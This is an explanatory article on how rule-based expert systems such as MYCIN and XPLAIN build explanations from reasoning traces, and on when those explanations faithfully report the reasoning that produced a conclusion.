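# How systems that reason backwards from a claim explain their conclusions, and when those explanations are faithful

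## What is a reasoning trace, and how does working backwards produce one?

A reasoning trace is the record a computer system keeps while it searches for support for a claim. It contains the goals the system pursued, the rules it tried, and what succeeded or failed. In the survey *Explaining reasoning*, Southwick (1991) writes that explanations based on such records began with MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s. Its designers kept a trace of the rules the program used and drew on it to answer users' questions.

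People want these records because they have to act on the conclusions. *Knowledge Representation Issues*, part of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook on artint.info, describes a system that advises doctors. Doctors are legally responsible for the treatment, so they need a way to check that the diagnosis is appropriate. The same record helps the system's builders find the faulty rule when the diagnosis is wrong.

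"Explanation" also has a second meaning, which is easy to confuse with this one. In Southwick's example, a dog comes in soaking wet, and someone guesses that it is raining. Rain would explain why the dog is wet. Southwick calls an account of how the person reached that guess a procedural or reasoning explanation. A trace supplies material for an account of the reasoning, but not for explaining why the dog is wet.

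### Rules, facts and goals

The simplest systems of this kind work with facts and rules. A fact is a statement that the system accepts outright, such as "Ana passed the course". A rule gives a conclusion and the conditions under which it holds. artint.info's *Propositional Definite Clauses* writes rules in the form

h ← a₁ ∧ … ∧ aₘ

which reads "h if a₁ and … and aₘ". The conclusion h is the head of the rule, and the conditions are its body. A fact is just a rule with an empty body (m = 0), and all the facts and rules together make up the knowledge base. The names in it mean nothing to the computer. A designer who replaced "trained" with "x17" throughout would get exactly the same search, and meaning comes in only when a person reads the result.

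Backward chaining is a search that starts from a goal, which is a claim the system is trying to establish. It finds rules that would conclude the goal and makes their conditions the next goals, repeating this until facts settle them or no rule applies. *LAMBADA* (2022), which applies the method to facts and rules written in ordinary English, gives a small example with the goal "Eric is nice". No fact settles this goal and only one rule concludes it, so that rule's three conditions become the new goals.

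Forward chaining works in the opposite direction, starting from the facts. It applies any rule whose conditions already hold, adds the conclusion to the known facts, and repeats until it can derive nothing new. According to artint.info, this proves everything that follows from the knowledge base, whereas backward chaining proves only what is relevant to the question. However, a backward search may prove the same thing several times, and it can get stuck in a loop. For example, given the rules "a if b" and "b if a", a naive search for a proof of a never stops.

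### One search, written out in full

Here is a knowledge base for a laboratory door.

- **Rule 1:** Ana may enter if she is trained and not suspended.
- **Rule 2:** Ana may enter if she is escorted.
- **Rule 3:** Ana is trained if she passed the course.
- **Facts:** Ana passed the course. Ana is escorted.

To determine whether Ana may enter, the system tries the rules in the order they are listed. This is the full trace.

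| Step | What the system does | Result | In the derivation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the goal "Ana may enter" and tries Rule 1 | Two new goals: "trained", "not suspended" | Yes (Rule 1) |
| 2 | Takes the goal "trained" and tries Rule 3 | One new goal: "passed the course" | Yes (Rule 3) |
| 3 | Looks for "passed the course" | Succeeds: it is a fact | Yes (the fact) |
| 4 | Returns to "trained" | Succeeds by Rule 3 | Yes |
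| 5 | Takes the goal "not suspended" and opens a separate search for "suspended" | The goal waits on that search | No |
| 6 | Looks for a fact or rule that would give "suspended" | Fails: there is none | No |
| 7 | Returns to "not suspended" | Succeeds, because step 6 failed | Yes, as a condition met |
| 8 | Returns to "Ana may enter" | Succeeds by Rule 1, and the search stops | Yes (the conclusion) |

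Steps 5 to 7 are unusual because nobody told the system that Ana is not suspended, and no rule concludes it. artint.info's *Complete Knowledge Assumption* describes how the system handles a condition of the form "not a". It starts a fresh proof of a, and if that proof fails, "not a" succeeds. This is called negation as failure. If the laboratory enters every suspension in the knowledge base, finding none is excellent evidence that a person isn't suspended. But if suspensions sit in somebody's inbox for a week, the system will keep concluding that people are in good standing when it has only failed to find a record of their suspension.

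The derivation is the successful part of the trace, the rules and facts that together yield the conclusion. For Ana, it consists of Rule 1, Rule 3, the fact about the course, and the condition "not suspended". We can see it compactly by following the set of things the system still has to prove, which artint.info uses to define the procedure. The search ends when the set is empty.

{may enter} → {trained, not suspended} → {passed the course, not suspended} → {not suspended} → { }

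That line doesn't include the search for a suspension. The system ran that search separately and crossed off the last item when it found none. So the derivation depends on a failed search that it does not contain, and anyone who sees only the derivation will find no support in it for "not suspended".

Rule 2 is missing from both the trace and the derivation because the system never tried it. If the rules had been in the other order, the system would have tried the escort rule first, found the fact, and stopped. The trace would have been about a third as long, with no mention of courses or suspensions. The answer would have been the same, because the search path almost entirely determines the trace but does not affect whether a claim follows from the knowledge base.

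If we add the fact that Ana *is* suspended and put the rules back in their original order, the system tries Rule 1 first. It proves that she is trained, then looks for a suspension and finds one, so Rule 1 fails. The system then backtracks, which means it returns to the last point where it had a choice, and tries Rule 2, which succeeds. This time the trace includes a valid proof that Ana is trained, but that proof isn't part of the derivation because the conclusion doesn't rest on it.

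Real traces look much like this, only longer. Prolog is a programming language that runs by backward chaining. In *textdebugger.md*, the debugging chapter of the manual for one version of SWI-Prolog, the tracer prints "call" when the search starts on a goal, "exit" when the goal succeeds, "redo" when the search goes back to look for another way to prove it, and "fail" when there is none. The manual's example has three facts about two rocks, two rules, and a request for a red rock. The trace takes eight lines to find the red rock and seven more to establish that there isn't another.

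When a program runs normally, optimisations remove some of the points that the tracer would print. SWI-Prolog has a debug mode that switches some of these optimisations off, but a program that normally runs without trouble can then run out of memory. The fullest trace therefore comes from a slightly different run than the one the user would otherwise have had. This is harmless for most purposes, but it means the record and the process can differ a little even in about the most transparent kind of program there is.

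Fifteen lines about two rocks is more than most readers want. In the textbook's system, a user who asks "how" after an answer gets the one rule that proved it, and can then ask "how" about each condition in turn. These replies draw only on the derivation. According to artint.info, the user needs to know nothing about the proof procedure or the actual computation. This makes the replies pleasant to read, but it also means that someone has already decided what to leave out of them.

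### Two things called supposing

A backward-chaining system starts with a claim, such as "Ana may enter", and tries to support it. The claim is a supposition in the sense that it is the system's starting goal, but the system does not treat it as true. In artint.info's notation, the search for a claim q starts from the line "yes ← q", which reads "the answer is yes if q". Here q is a condition the system still has to prove. If the search fails to support q, the system has no conclusion to offer.

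An assumption is a statement that a system accepts without proof unless an argument against it succeeds. For example, a system might assume from the start that Ana is not suspended, and drop that assumption if it finds a suspension.

Assumptions need to be kept separate from claims that rules must establish. *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation*, by Francesca Toni, sets out a formal system in which every assumption automatically has a one-line argument in its favour, which uses no rules and rests on the assumption itself. That is fine for "not suspended", which is meant to be accepted until there is evidence against it. But if "Ana may enter" were declared an assumption, it would have support before any rule was applied. The working methods that the tutorial describes prevent this by not allowing an assumption to be the head of a rule. "Ana may enter" is the head of two rules, so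 it cannot be an assumption.

### Reasons against

A rule system like the one at the laboratory door looks for support for a claim. An argument-based system represents reasons both for and against a claim, and the outcome depends on how those reasons interact. Here, an argument is a claim together with the rules, facts and assumptions offered to support it. One argument attacks another when it gives a reason to reject the other argument or one of its assumptions.

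Toni's tutorial introduces the idea with a plate of lasagna. You are out for a walk, and a friend offers some round.

- The first argument is that you should take it, because it looks delicious and eating it will make you happy.
- The second is that you probably have no fork and your hands are dirty, so you should leave it to the others.
- The third is that you may have a fork after all.

With only the first two arguments, the second attacks the first, nothing attacks the second, and the case for lasagna fails. Adding the third, which attacks the second, restores the case for lasagna. The wording of the first argument hasn't changed, but its status has, because of an argument two steps away. A record of how the first argument was constructed would not show why.

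There are several ways to make this exact. *Assumption-Based Argumentation*, by Čyras, Fan and colleagues, describes one in which each assumption has a designated contrary. One argument attacks another if its claim is the contrary of one of the other's assumptions. Arguments can be attacked only through their assumptions, so an argument that rests on none cannot be attacked. A designer who thinks a rule is open to challenge can always add an assumption to its conditions.

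In this form, the laboratory example gives two arguments that Ana may enter. One is based on her training and the assumption that she is not suspended, and the other on her escort, with no assumptions. If a suspension is on record, there is an argument for "Ana is suspended", the contrary of that assumption. This defeats the training argument but not the escort argument, so Ana may still enter with her escort while suspended. Rule 2 may not have been intended to allow this.

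The original laboratory system is a borderline case of an argument-based system. It checked for one objection, a suspension, and would not have applied Rule 1 if one had been on record. According to artint.info, such rules can be thought of as components of arguments, with the negated condition as the place where an opponent can undermine them. But that simple language allows only positive arguments, while richer theories have positive and negative arguments that attack each other. The laboratory system only checks that the objection fails before it applies Rule 1, and the resulting derivation does not show that an objection was ever considered.

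### Faithful to what?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports the process that produced the conclusion. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. It is post hoc if it was put together after the conclusion, by a different process from the one that reached it.

Ana's case shows that an explanation can be plausible and valid but unfaithful. Under the original facts, with no suspension, a guard asks why the door opened. A second program, which has access to the knowledge base and the answer but not to the trace, correctly replies that Ana has an escort. This explanation is plausible because the guard can see the escort, and it is a valid proof because Rule 2 and the fact about the escort yield the conclusion. But the system that opened the door never tried Rule 2, so the explanation is post hoc and unfaithful. A guard who believes it will wrongly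 expect the door to stay shut when Ana comes back alone.

The reply "she passed the course and is not suspended" is better because it reports the derivation correctly. But it doesn't show that "not suspended" means "we looked and found nothing", which the guard might well want to know if the suspension records are a week behind. An explanation can drop, reorder or reword only so much of a trace before it stops being a report of the search. The limit depends on how the trace is made readable and on what the readable version is faithful to, two questions that are easy to confuse. The readable version could be faithful to the whole search, to the derivation alone, or only to the rules and facts from which somebody could have reached the same answer.

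## How did MYCIN explain itself, and what could its trace not explain?

MYCIN advised doctors on which organisms were probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. It worked backwards through rules that its designers had written with medical experts, and it asked the doctor whenever it needed a fact about the patient.

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe first added a command, RULE, that displayed the LISP code for the rule behind the current question. The group realised that showing a doctor the same rule in English would partly justify the question. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY, added the command HOW, and built the record that both commands use.

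### The history tree

That record is the history tree, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in detail in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. MYCIN builds it during the consultation. Each node stands for one goal and holds what the program did to settle it: the questions it asked the doctor, the rules it tried, and whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why. When a rule's condition sets up a new goal, that goal gets its own node below the one that contains the rule.

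Here is part of a tree from their paper, for an organism found in a patient's blood.

- Goal: the organism's identity. MYCIN asked question 7. It tried Rule 009, which failed at its first condition, and Rule 003, which succeeded.
  - Goal: the organism's gram stain. MYCIN asked question 11. There were no rules to try.
  - Goal: the organism's category. MYCIN tried Rule 037, which succeeded.
    - Goal: whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN asked question 15. There were no rules to try.

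A gram stain is a laboratory dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups, and the category is the organism's wider family. MYCIN needed the category to test a condition in Rule 003, and it asked about the hospital to test a condition in Rule 037.

The tree records failures as well as successes, so a doctor could ask why MYCIN had ruled something out. In one session, a user asked about streptococcus. MYCIN found the only rule that could have identified the organism as such, Rule 033, and replied that it had never tried the rule because the organism was already known not to be round.

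MYCIN also avoided the loops that trap a naive backward search. In one case, it was trying to identify an organism, which required information about an earlier organism, then about the current organism's use of oxygen, then about the current organism's category. Rule 112 would have inferred the category from the identity, but the identity was MYCIN's original goal, so it skipped the rule. A user who asked why could see the whole loop.

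To produce these replies, MYCIN needed both the tree and facts about how the program handles rules, for example that it skips a rule when one of the conditions is already false. Programmers built these facts into small routines that Scott and colleagues call specialists, each of which answers one type of question. MYCIN didn't get the facts by reading its own rule interpreter, the code that runs the rules. So the rules in an explanation are the ones the program runs, but statements about how it handles them depend on a programmer's understanding of the interpreter. If somebody changed the interpreter without updating the specialists, some explanations would become false, and a reader couldn't tell from the explanations themselves.

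### Putting the rules into English

MYCIN's designers wrote its rules from a library of about 60 building blocks, or primitives. Rule 009 uses three of them. One joins conditions with "and", SAME checks that an attribute has a certain value, and CONCLUDE draws the conclusion. This is the rule's last line:

(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)

A template lists what goes in each slot of CONCLUDE. CNTXT is the thing the rule is about, here an organism. The next slots hold the attribute, its value, and the tally, which is how certain the rule's conditions are. The final number is the rule's strength, so 800 means 0.8.

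Each primitive also has an English template, and MYCIN fills its blanks with translations of what is in the primitive's slots. In the English version of Rule 009, if the organism is gram-negative and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria.

Designers could therefore add a rule made of existing primitives without writing an explanation for it. The alternative, known as canned text, is to store a ready-made sentence beside each rule. Swartout (1983) objects in *XPLAIN* that programmers can change the code and the sentences independently, so it is hard to keep the sentences consistent with what the program does. MYCIN's translations avoid this problem because changing a rule also changes its English translation.

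### Question 15

Scott and colleagues print a dialogue that shows WHY and HOW in use. MYCIN's question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY.

When the user asks WHY, MYCIN moves up the goal tree to find the rule that needs the fact and the goal one level up that the rule would help to settle. Because "why" can mean several things, MYCIN first restates the question as it has interpreted it. It then replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, and prints Rule 037 with the settled conditions separated from the open one.

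Three conditions are settled: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning it can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes E. coli. The rule's other conclusion is weak evidence (0.1) for Pseudomonas aeruginosa. MYCIN prints that conclusion last because it doesn't bear on the category.

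The doctor types WHY again, which moves the explanation up another level. The category matters because Rule 003 uses it to help determine the organism's identity. One condition of that rule is already met, because the blood culture came from a sterile source. If the organism also grows in air the same way as at least one member of its category, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.9) that each matching member is the organism's identity.

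The doctor uses HOW to move down the tree, referring to statements by the numbers MYCIN gives them in its replies. For example, the doctor can enter HOW 1.3 to ask how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative. MYCIN replies that Rule 027 gave evidence of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). For HOW 1.1, which is about the gram stain, the reply is "You said so", with a reference to question 11.

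MYCIN gets the value of an attribute either from rules or from the user, so a doctor who keeps typing HOW will usually reach an answer he or she entered earlier. This is useful if that answer was a slip.

(The tree and the dialogue don't quite fit together. In the dialogue the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, so Rule 009 should have failed at its second condition, which requires a round organism, and not at its first. The two illustrations may come from different sessions.)

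These replies are faithful because MYCIN takes them from the record of its search, and the rules it prints are the ones it runs. HOW shows part of the derivation of something MYCIN has already concluded, while WHY gives the reason for a question before anyone knows whether the answer will help establish a conclusion. If the doctor answers that the patient did catch the infection in hospital, Rule 037 fails and is not part of the derivation, but the explanation of question 15 was still correct.

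MYCIN's replies can also leave out conflicting evidence. The reply to WHY lists the organism being facultative among the facts "already established". The doctor sees the evidence of 0.2 that it is anaerobic only after typing HOW 1.3.

### What the numbers mean

The numbers are certainty factors. Scott and colleagues define the factor in a rule as a measure of how strongly we would believe the conclusion if the rule's conditions were definitely true. MYCIN multiplies this by the certainty of the conditions to get the rule's contribution. If two pieces of evidence with factors x and y support the same conclusion, it combines them as

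x + y(1 − x)

so each new piece of evidence covers a fraction of the remaining distance to 1.

In one published session, a doctor asks how MYCIN concluded that an organism is E. coli. The doctor had suggested E. coli earlier with a certainty of 0.3. Rule 021 then raised the total to 0.47, Rule 084 to 0.55, and Rule 003 to 0.74. MYCIN prints these running totals, but they can mislead readers about how much each rule contributed, because the same contribution adds less when the total is already high. Rule 003 raised the total by 0.19 and Rule 021 raised it by 0.17, but the formula for combining certainties implies that their contributions were about 0.42 and 0.24.

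Certainty factors are not ordinary probabilities either. In the same paper, MYCIN lists eight possible identities for a single organism, from E. coli at 0.74 down to salmonella at 0.02. The eight numbers add up to about 2.5, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive identities cannot add up to more than 1.

### Accurate answers that do not help

William Clancey, one of Scott's co-authors, tried to use MYCIN to teach medical students. He built a tutoring program, GUIDON, on top of its rules and explanation facility. He was surprised by how little the facility could help students, and Clancey (1983) explains why in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*.

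One of his examples starts with question 23 of a consultation, which is whether the patient, J. Smith, is a compromised host (someone with weak defences against infection). The user types WHY three times and gets these replies, each with its rule.

1. The answer will help to determine whether Smith is immunosuppressed. By Rule 343, if he is not a compromised host, he is definitely not immunosuppressed.
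2. That will help to determine whether he has received corticosteroids. By Rule 395, if he is not immunosuppressed, he definitely has not.
3. That will help to determine which organisms are causing the infection. By Rule 543, if he has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, and he is receiving corticosteroids, there is some evidence for E. coli (0.4) and two other organisms.

All three replies are accurate, but a student would learn very little medicine from them. Steroids weaken the immune system, and a weakened immune system makes someone a compromised host. Rules 343 and 395 run in the opposite direction, from "not a compromised host" to "no steroids". They save effort by letting MYCIN infer the answers to two narrower questions when the answer to the broad one is no. That is a sensible reason for asking question 23, but none of the replies mentions it or explains what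 steroids have to do with E. coli.

The cause is how MYCIN interprets the WHY command. Clancey describes WHY as having one internal translation: in what rule does this goal appear, and what goal does the rule conclude about? MYCIN always answers that question correctly, even when the student wanted to know something else.

### Why one question comes before another

A student might ask why MYCIN raised one possibility before another. Rule 535 links alcoholism to certain causes of meningitis, and Rule 543 links steroids to certain causes. MYCIN tries rules in numerical order, so it asks about alcohol first. The rules are numbered in the order in which people entered them.

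In one consultation, questions 31 to 39 cover surgery, neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, infection in hospital, inflammation of the throat, ear infection, removal of the spleen, and burns. According to Clancey, the program is applying rules exhaustively in a fixed and arbitrary order, and there is no diagnostic plan at this level, although a student would naturally look for one.

The laboratory door system also tried its rules in the order they were listed. In both systems, the faithful answer to "why did you consider this first?" is that its rule was listed first. A medical reason would be false, even though it would sound much better to a student.

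By contrast, the rule's author chose the order of conditions *inside* a rule. Rule 543 checks that the infection is meningitis before it checks that the meningitis is bacterial. Clancey listed MYCIN's goals in the order the program settles them and found a plan that doctors would recognise: establish that there is an infection, then that it is meningitis, then that it is bacterial, and then look for particular bacteria. There was a good reason for the order of the conditions, but nobody had recorded it, so the program cannot explain the plan it follows.

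### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey sorts the missing knowledge into three kinds. This is how they apply to Rule 543, the steroids rule.

| Kind of knowledge | What it contains | For the steroids rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A plan for ordering goals and hypotheses | Consider factors that widen the range of possible causes |
| Structure | Classifications that connect the plan to medical facts | Steroid use can make someone a compromised host, which suggests unusual causes of bacterial meningitis |
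| Support | The reason why the rule holds | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

Davis had already made some strategy explicit with meta-rules, which are rules about the order in which to use other rules. One meta-rule, for abscesses in the pelvis, recommends trying rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention a different group of bacteria. Clancey points out that the meta-rule leaves out the principle behind it, which is to consider common causes first. MYCIN therefore still can't explain why it tries the rules in that order.

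In a later program, NEOMYCIN, Clancey and his colleagues wrote such principles as general rules. One rule is that if a disease has unusual causes, the program should pursue them. A separate classification supplies the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. Since NEOMYCIN uses the principle to decide what to do next, an explanation that cites the principle can faithfully report its strategy.

Support, or rule justification, is the reason a rule holds. Clancey's best-known example is a rule against giving tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. The rule doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth.

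MYCIN can correctly apply the rule against giving children tetracycline without the reason behind it, which is that the drug can discolour their teeth. A doctor needs the reason to recognise exceptions. If an infection may kill a child and tetracycline would treat it, discoloured teeth are an acceptable harm. Neither MYCIN nor a doctor who knows only the rule can make that judgement.

Not every rule needs so much explaining. Clancey finds four kinds of justification in MYCIN's rules:

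- An identification rule classifies something by its properties, as when a laboratory result suggests a type of bacterium.
- A world fact rule relies on common knowledge, such as that a male patient is not pregnant.
- A domain fact rule follows from a medical definition. If a patient swallowed a drug that the gut absorbs poorly, the patient did not receive an adequate dose.
- A causal rule depends on a process in the body, as the tetracycline rule does.

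For the first three kinds of rule, stating the fact or definition is usually enough. Causal rules are harder to explain because there is no obvious place to stop. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could go on to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, and then to chemical bonding in general. Clancey argues that people are satisfied when an explanation reaches something they already understand. Most readers stop at discoloured teeth because they already understand why these are undesirable.

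The certainty factors also need justification. Clancey found that the factors in causal rules generally combine how strong the evidence is with how important it is to consider the diagnosis when choosing a treatment. A factor for E. coli may be 0.4 partly because missing E. coli would be dangerous. Since the rule stores only the combined number, no explanation can separate the two judgements afterwards.

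### Whose reasoning is a justification?

Clancey thinks the experts who wrote the rules mostly did not have the justifications in mind. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't. Other answers came so slowly and tentatively that the physicians clearly were not reporting steps they had consciously gone through.

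So a justification may be true without describing anyone's reasoning, and it may be useful even if it is false. Teachers have long told medical students to think of bacteria "eating glucose" to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Clancey reports that biological research has discredited the explanation, but it still works as a memory aid.

He also wrote a program that generates justifications for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. The program relates each rule to a standard story of infection: the organism enters the body, travels to a site, reproduces and causes symptoms. Its justification for the alcoholism rule is that an alcoholic patient may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which lets organisms into the lungs, and that alcoholism makes the patient a compromised host.

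This is a much better answer for a student than the text of Rule 535. But MYCIN contained no such explanation when it reached its diagnosis. The output may well be correct as an account of why the rule holds, though it is post hoc as an account of how MYCIN reached its conclusion.

Clancey doubts that building the causal story into the rules, so that the system has to reason through it, would always remove the difference. Often nobody can observe how an organism entered the body, and doctors infer the route from the diagnosis. In those cases, a system that had to prove the route first could not reach a diagnosis.

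Clancey also credits MYCIN's uniform rules with making the system quick to build and test at a time when people knew little about building such systems. Because the medical knowledge was written out in rules, he could examine it and find what was missing.

### XPLAIN: keep the record of how the program was made

William Swartout encountered the same problem in another program, MIT's Digitalis Therapy Advisor. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but its toxic dose is not much larger than its useful one. The Advisor lowered the dose when it found conditions that make a patient more sensitive to the drug.

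The Advisor produced explanations by translating its code and execution trace into English. One explanation describes the program adding myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, to one list, removing it from another, setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and adding myxedema to a third list. These steps all happened, but most are bookkeeping, and a doctor has to guess from the number that the dose is about to go down.

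In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use the Advisor and ask him questions aloud. He didn't analyse the results formally, but he noticed three types of question. People asked how the program did something, why this was a reasonable thing to do, and what the program's own questions meant. For example, one subject didn't know how to answer when asked whether a patient's kidney function was stable, because it was stable but not normal. A translation of the code can answer only questions about how. The programmers knew the reasons when they wrote the code, but the code works without them, just as someone can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

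Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the program and record how it did so. His system, XPLAIN, starts with two bodies of knowledge. The domain model contains medical facts, mostly about what causes what. The domain principles are general methods, such as how to allow for a patient's sensitivity to a drug. A component called the Writer combines them to produce the program.

1. The Writer takes a goal, at first "administer digitalis", and finds a principle for achieving it. The principle breaks the goal into smaller ones, such as "anticipate toxicity".
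2. The principle for anticipating toxicity includes a pattern, which the Writer compares with the domain model. The pattern is a finding that can cause a dangerous change in the patient, where too much of the drug can cause the same change. In a simplified version of the model, two findings fit: low potassium in the blood and high calcium.
3. The principle also includes a method: if the finding is present, reduce the dose, and otherwise leave it alone. The Writer makes one copy for potassium and one for calcium.
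4. It then works out what should happen if a patient has both. It checks in the domain model that neither finding causes the other and that their effects add up. Both are true, so it places the two checks in sequence, and a patient with both findings gets two reductions. It also requires each reduction to multiply the dose by a number below 1, so that the dose can never become negative.
5. The steps it has produced become new goals, and the process continues until only basic operations, such as arithmetic, are left.

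The result is a tree that Swartout calls the refinement structure. It has the abstract goal at the top and the finished program at the bottom, and it records the facts that matched each pattern in between.

XPLAIN's refinement structure resembles MYCIN's history tree, which MYCIN builds during a consultation with one patient. But XPLAIN builds its structure while it is writing the program, before there is any patient.

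### An explanation from XPLAIN

When the new Advisor prompts for the patient's potassium level, the doctor types "why?". XPLAIN finds the current step in the refinement structure and produces a three-part answer. The first part is the larger goal, anticipating digitalis toxicity. The second fills in the pattern from the domain model. Low potassium increases the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. This may lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the rhythm, and digitalis increases automaticity too. The third part is the step itself, reducing the dose if potassium is low.

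When the next question is about calcium and the doctor types "why?" again, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer. It keeps track of what it has already explained, so it leaves out the part about fibrillation and points out that calcium works the same way as potassium.

The old Advisor answered a "why?" about calcium by listing its goals. It was trying to begin therapy, one step of that was to check sensitivities, and it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. MYCIN would give a similar reply. The Advisor's reply is as accurate as XPLAIN's, but it shows the doctor only where the program is in its procedure, while XPLAIN's also explains why the procedure contains that step.

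XPLAIN can still report what it did for a particular patient. In one example, the patient's calcium level of 13 is above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplies the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 and gets 0.20. It can also hide bookkeeping from doctors, because the people who write the domain principles mark the steps that would interest only a programmer.

Whether the causal part of the explanation is faithful depends on which process we mean. When the program runs, it compares 13 with 11 and does a multiplication to produce the dose of 0.20. It doesn't use the fact that calcium increases automaticity. But the Writer did use that fact as a reason to add the calcium check to the program, so XPLAIN's justification is a faithful report of how the program was written. Clancey's meningitis program, by contrast, connected a causal story to rules that other people had already written.

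Swartout considered an analyser that would work backwards from a finished program to the reasons behind it, but rejected the idea partly because the result could be ambiguous. The analyser would also need about as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN already has, and with that knowledge, writing the program is easier than analysing it.

An explanation can be faithful to the program's design and still be medically wrong. If the domain model contained a false causal link, the Writer could build a bad step from it, and XPLAIN would justify the step with the same false link. A doctor could at least read the claim and object to it.

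Building the system did uncover one such mistake. The old Advisor treated myxedema as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. When Swartout tried to fit it into the new domain model, its effect did not add to the others as the principle required. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates, rather than increasing sensitivity to it. The old program's explanation of the 0.67 had faithfully reported a step that rested on an error, and a reader could not have noticed the error from the trace.

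### What it costs

Someone has to write the domain model and the principles before XPLAIN can generate a program. Swartout planned to record the reasons by hand, because he thought getting a computer to write the program would be too difficult. He changed his mind once he saw how much the system had to represent to explain a program properly. He argues that generating the program is not much harder once that knowledge is in place.

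Swartout could use much of the same causal model to anticipate toxicity and to detect it, and the principle about sensitivity would apply to other drugs. But XPLAIN covered only part of the Digitalis Advisor. It could not yet judge whether the treatment was working or adjust the dose in response, and it had no model of how the body removes the drug. Swartout expected adding these to take a fair amount of programming but to pose no major conceptual difficulty. His prediction concerned only one drug, while MYCIN covered a whole field of medicine in which, according to Clancey, many causal steps cannot be observed.

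XPLAIN also couldn't explain some things, such as the checks in step 4, although whether two conditions have additive effects is a medical question that a doctor might well ask. Swartout was also willing to give up some accuracy to make an explanation easier to understand. A newer version of the Advisor reduced the dose gradually as potassium fell, while an older one used a single cut-off. He suggested that XPLAIN might describe the older method first, as a "white lie". The explanation would be unfaithful until the system added the correction.

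Swartout and his colleagues continued this work in the Explainable Expert Systems project at the University of Southern California. The project still generated a program from explicit knowledge and used the record of that process to explain it, but it also represented the definitions of terms separately. In XPLAIN, the pattern for toxicity in effect defined "sensitivity", but nothing in the system marked it as a definition, and Swartout expected trouble if one pattern had to define several terms at once. With separate definitions, a system can explain what a term means as well as why it uses a method, though someone has to write those definitions too.

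## How is a proof turned into an argument that people can read?

Swartout improved on MYCIN's explanations by adding medical knowledge and having a computer write the program from it. A group at the University of Liverpool tried a method that took much less work. They kept the rules unchanged and added one word to each condition to indicate its purpose.

Bench-Capon, Lowes and McEnery (1991), in *Argument-based explanation of logic programs*, accept that explanations in MYCIN's style report the reasoning faithfully and help people find faulty rules. Their complaint is that everyone else gets a recital of the search, when they wanted the sort of answer an expert would give. Their example is a rule for "old". John is old if:

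- John is a man,
- John's age is some number A,
- A is greater than 70, and
- John is not Tibetan.

(The last condition supposes, for the sake of the example, that Tibetans live exceptionally long. Bench-Capon, in *The Long and Winding Road*, a retrospective on his work, replaces them with people who have drunk the elixir of youth.)

Suppose someone asks why John, who is 80, counts as old. A system that recites its proof replies that it can show that John is a man, that he is 80 and that 80 is greater than 70, but cannot show that he is Tibetan. Most people only want to hear that John is 80, though a few might also want the rule that men over 70 are old. Nobody needs to hear that 80 is greater than 70, and the remark about John being Tibetan would puzzle anyone with no reason to think he was.

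Bench-Capon and colleagues conclude that the system has given a proof when the user wanted an argument. A proof lists premises from which the conclusion follows logically, and they all have equal standing because the rule fails if any one of them does. An argument presents the reasoning in a way that convinces the person receiving it. "Argument" here has a narrower meaning than it has had so far, because the contents must also suit an audience. The speaker can leave out what the audience already accepts and merge "his age is 80" and "80 is greater than 70" into "he is over 70".

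To select premises like this, a system has to know the role of each condition in the rule. "John is a man" identifies the kind of thing the rule covers, since dogs grow old much sooner. "John's age is A" looks up a number, a step that is expected to succeed. "A is greater than 70" is the main test, and "not Tibetan" handles an exception. The program doesn't record these roles because the right answer can be derived without them.

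In an earlier program, Bench-Capon and McEnery had given each rule a ready-made sentence with blanks for the name and the age. This gave them precise control over the explanation, but they had to write a new sentence for every rule. They wanted one pattern that would fit any argument, and found it in the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin.

### Toulmin's scheme

Toulmin described the parts of an everyday argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). The Liverpool group kept four of them, dropped two and added two of their own.

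| Part | What it does | For John | In the 1991 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what the argument is meant to establish | John is old | Kept |
| Data | Gives the facts that support the claim | John is 80 | Kept |
| Warrant | Gives the rule that leads from the data to the claim | Old if aged over 70 | Kept |
| Rebuttal | Names an exception to the rule | Unless he is Tibetan | Kept |
| Qualifier | Shows how strongly the argument supports the claim | "Presumably" | Dropped |
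| Backing | Gives a reason to accept the warrant | Figures on how long men live | Dropped |
| Context | Identifies the sort of thing the rule covers | John is a man | Added |
| Basis | Restates the warrant with the context included | Old if a man and aged over 70 | Added |

These arguments leave out the qualifier because the logic in these programs has no way to express "presumably". They also leave out backing, another name for rule justification, because a logic program contains its rules but not the reasons to believe them. An argument can therefore include the age limit of 70 but not the reason for it. MYCIN's explanations have the same gap.

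The two additions solve a problem with "John is a man". In the English rule, "all men over 70 are old", the word "men" defines what the rule covers. In the program, being a man is just one more condition, so without the additions it would have to go under data, as if it were a reason to think that John is old. It is actually a reason to apply the rule for men rather than the rule for dogs, which might set the limit at 10.

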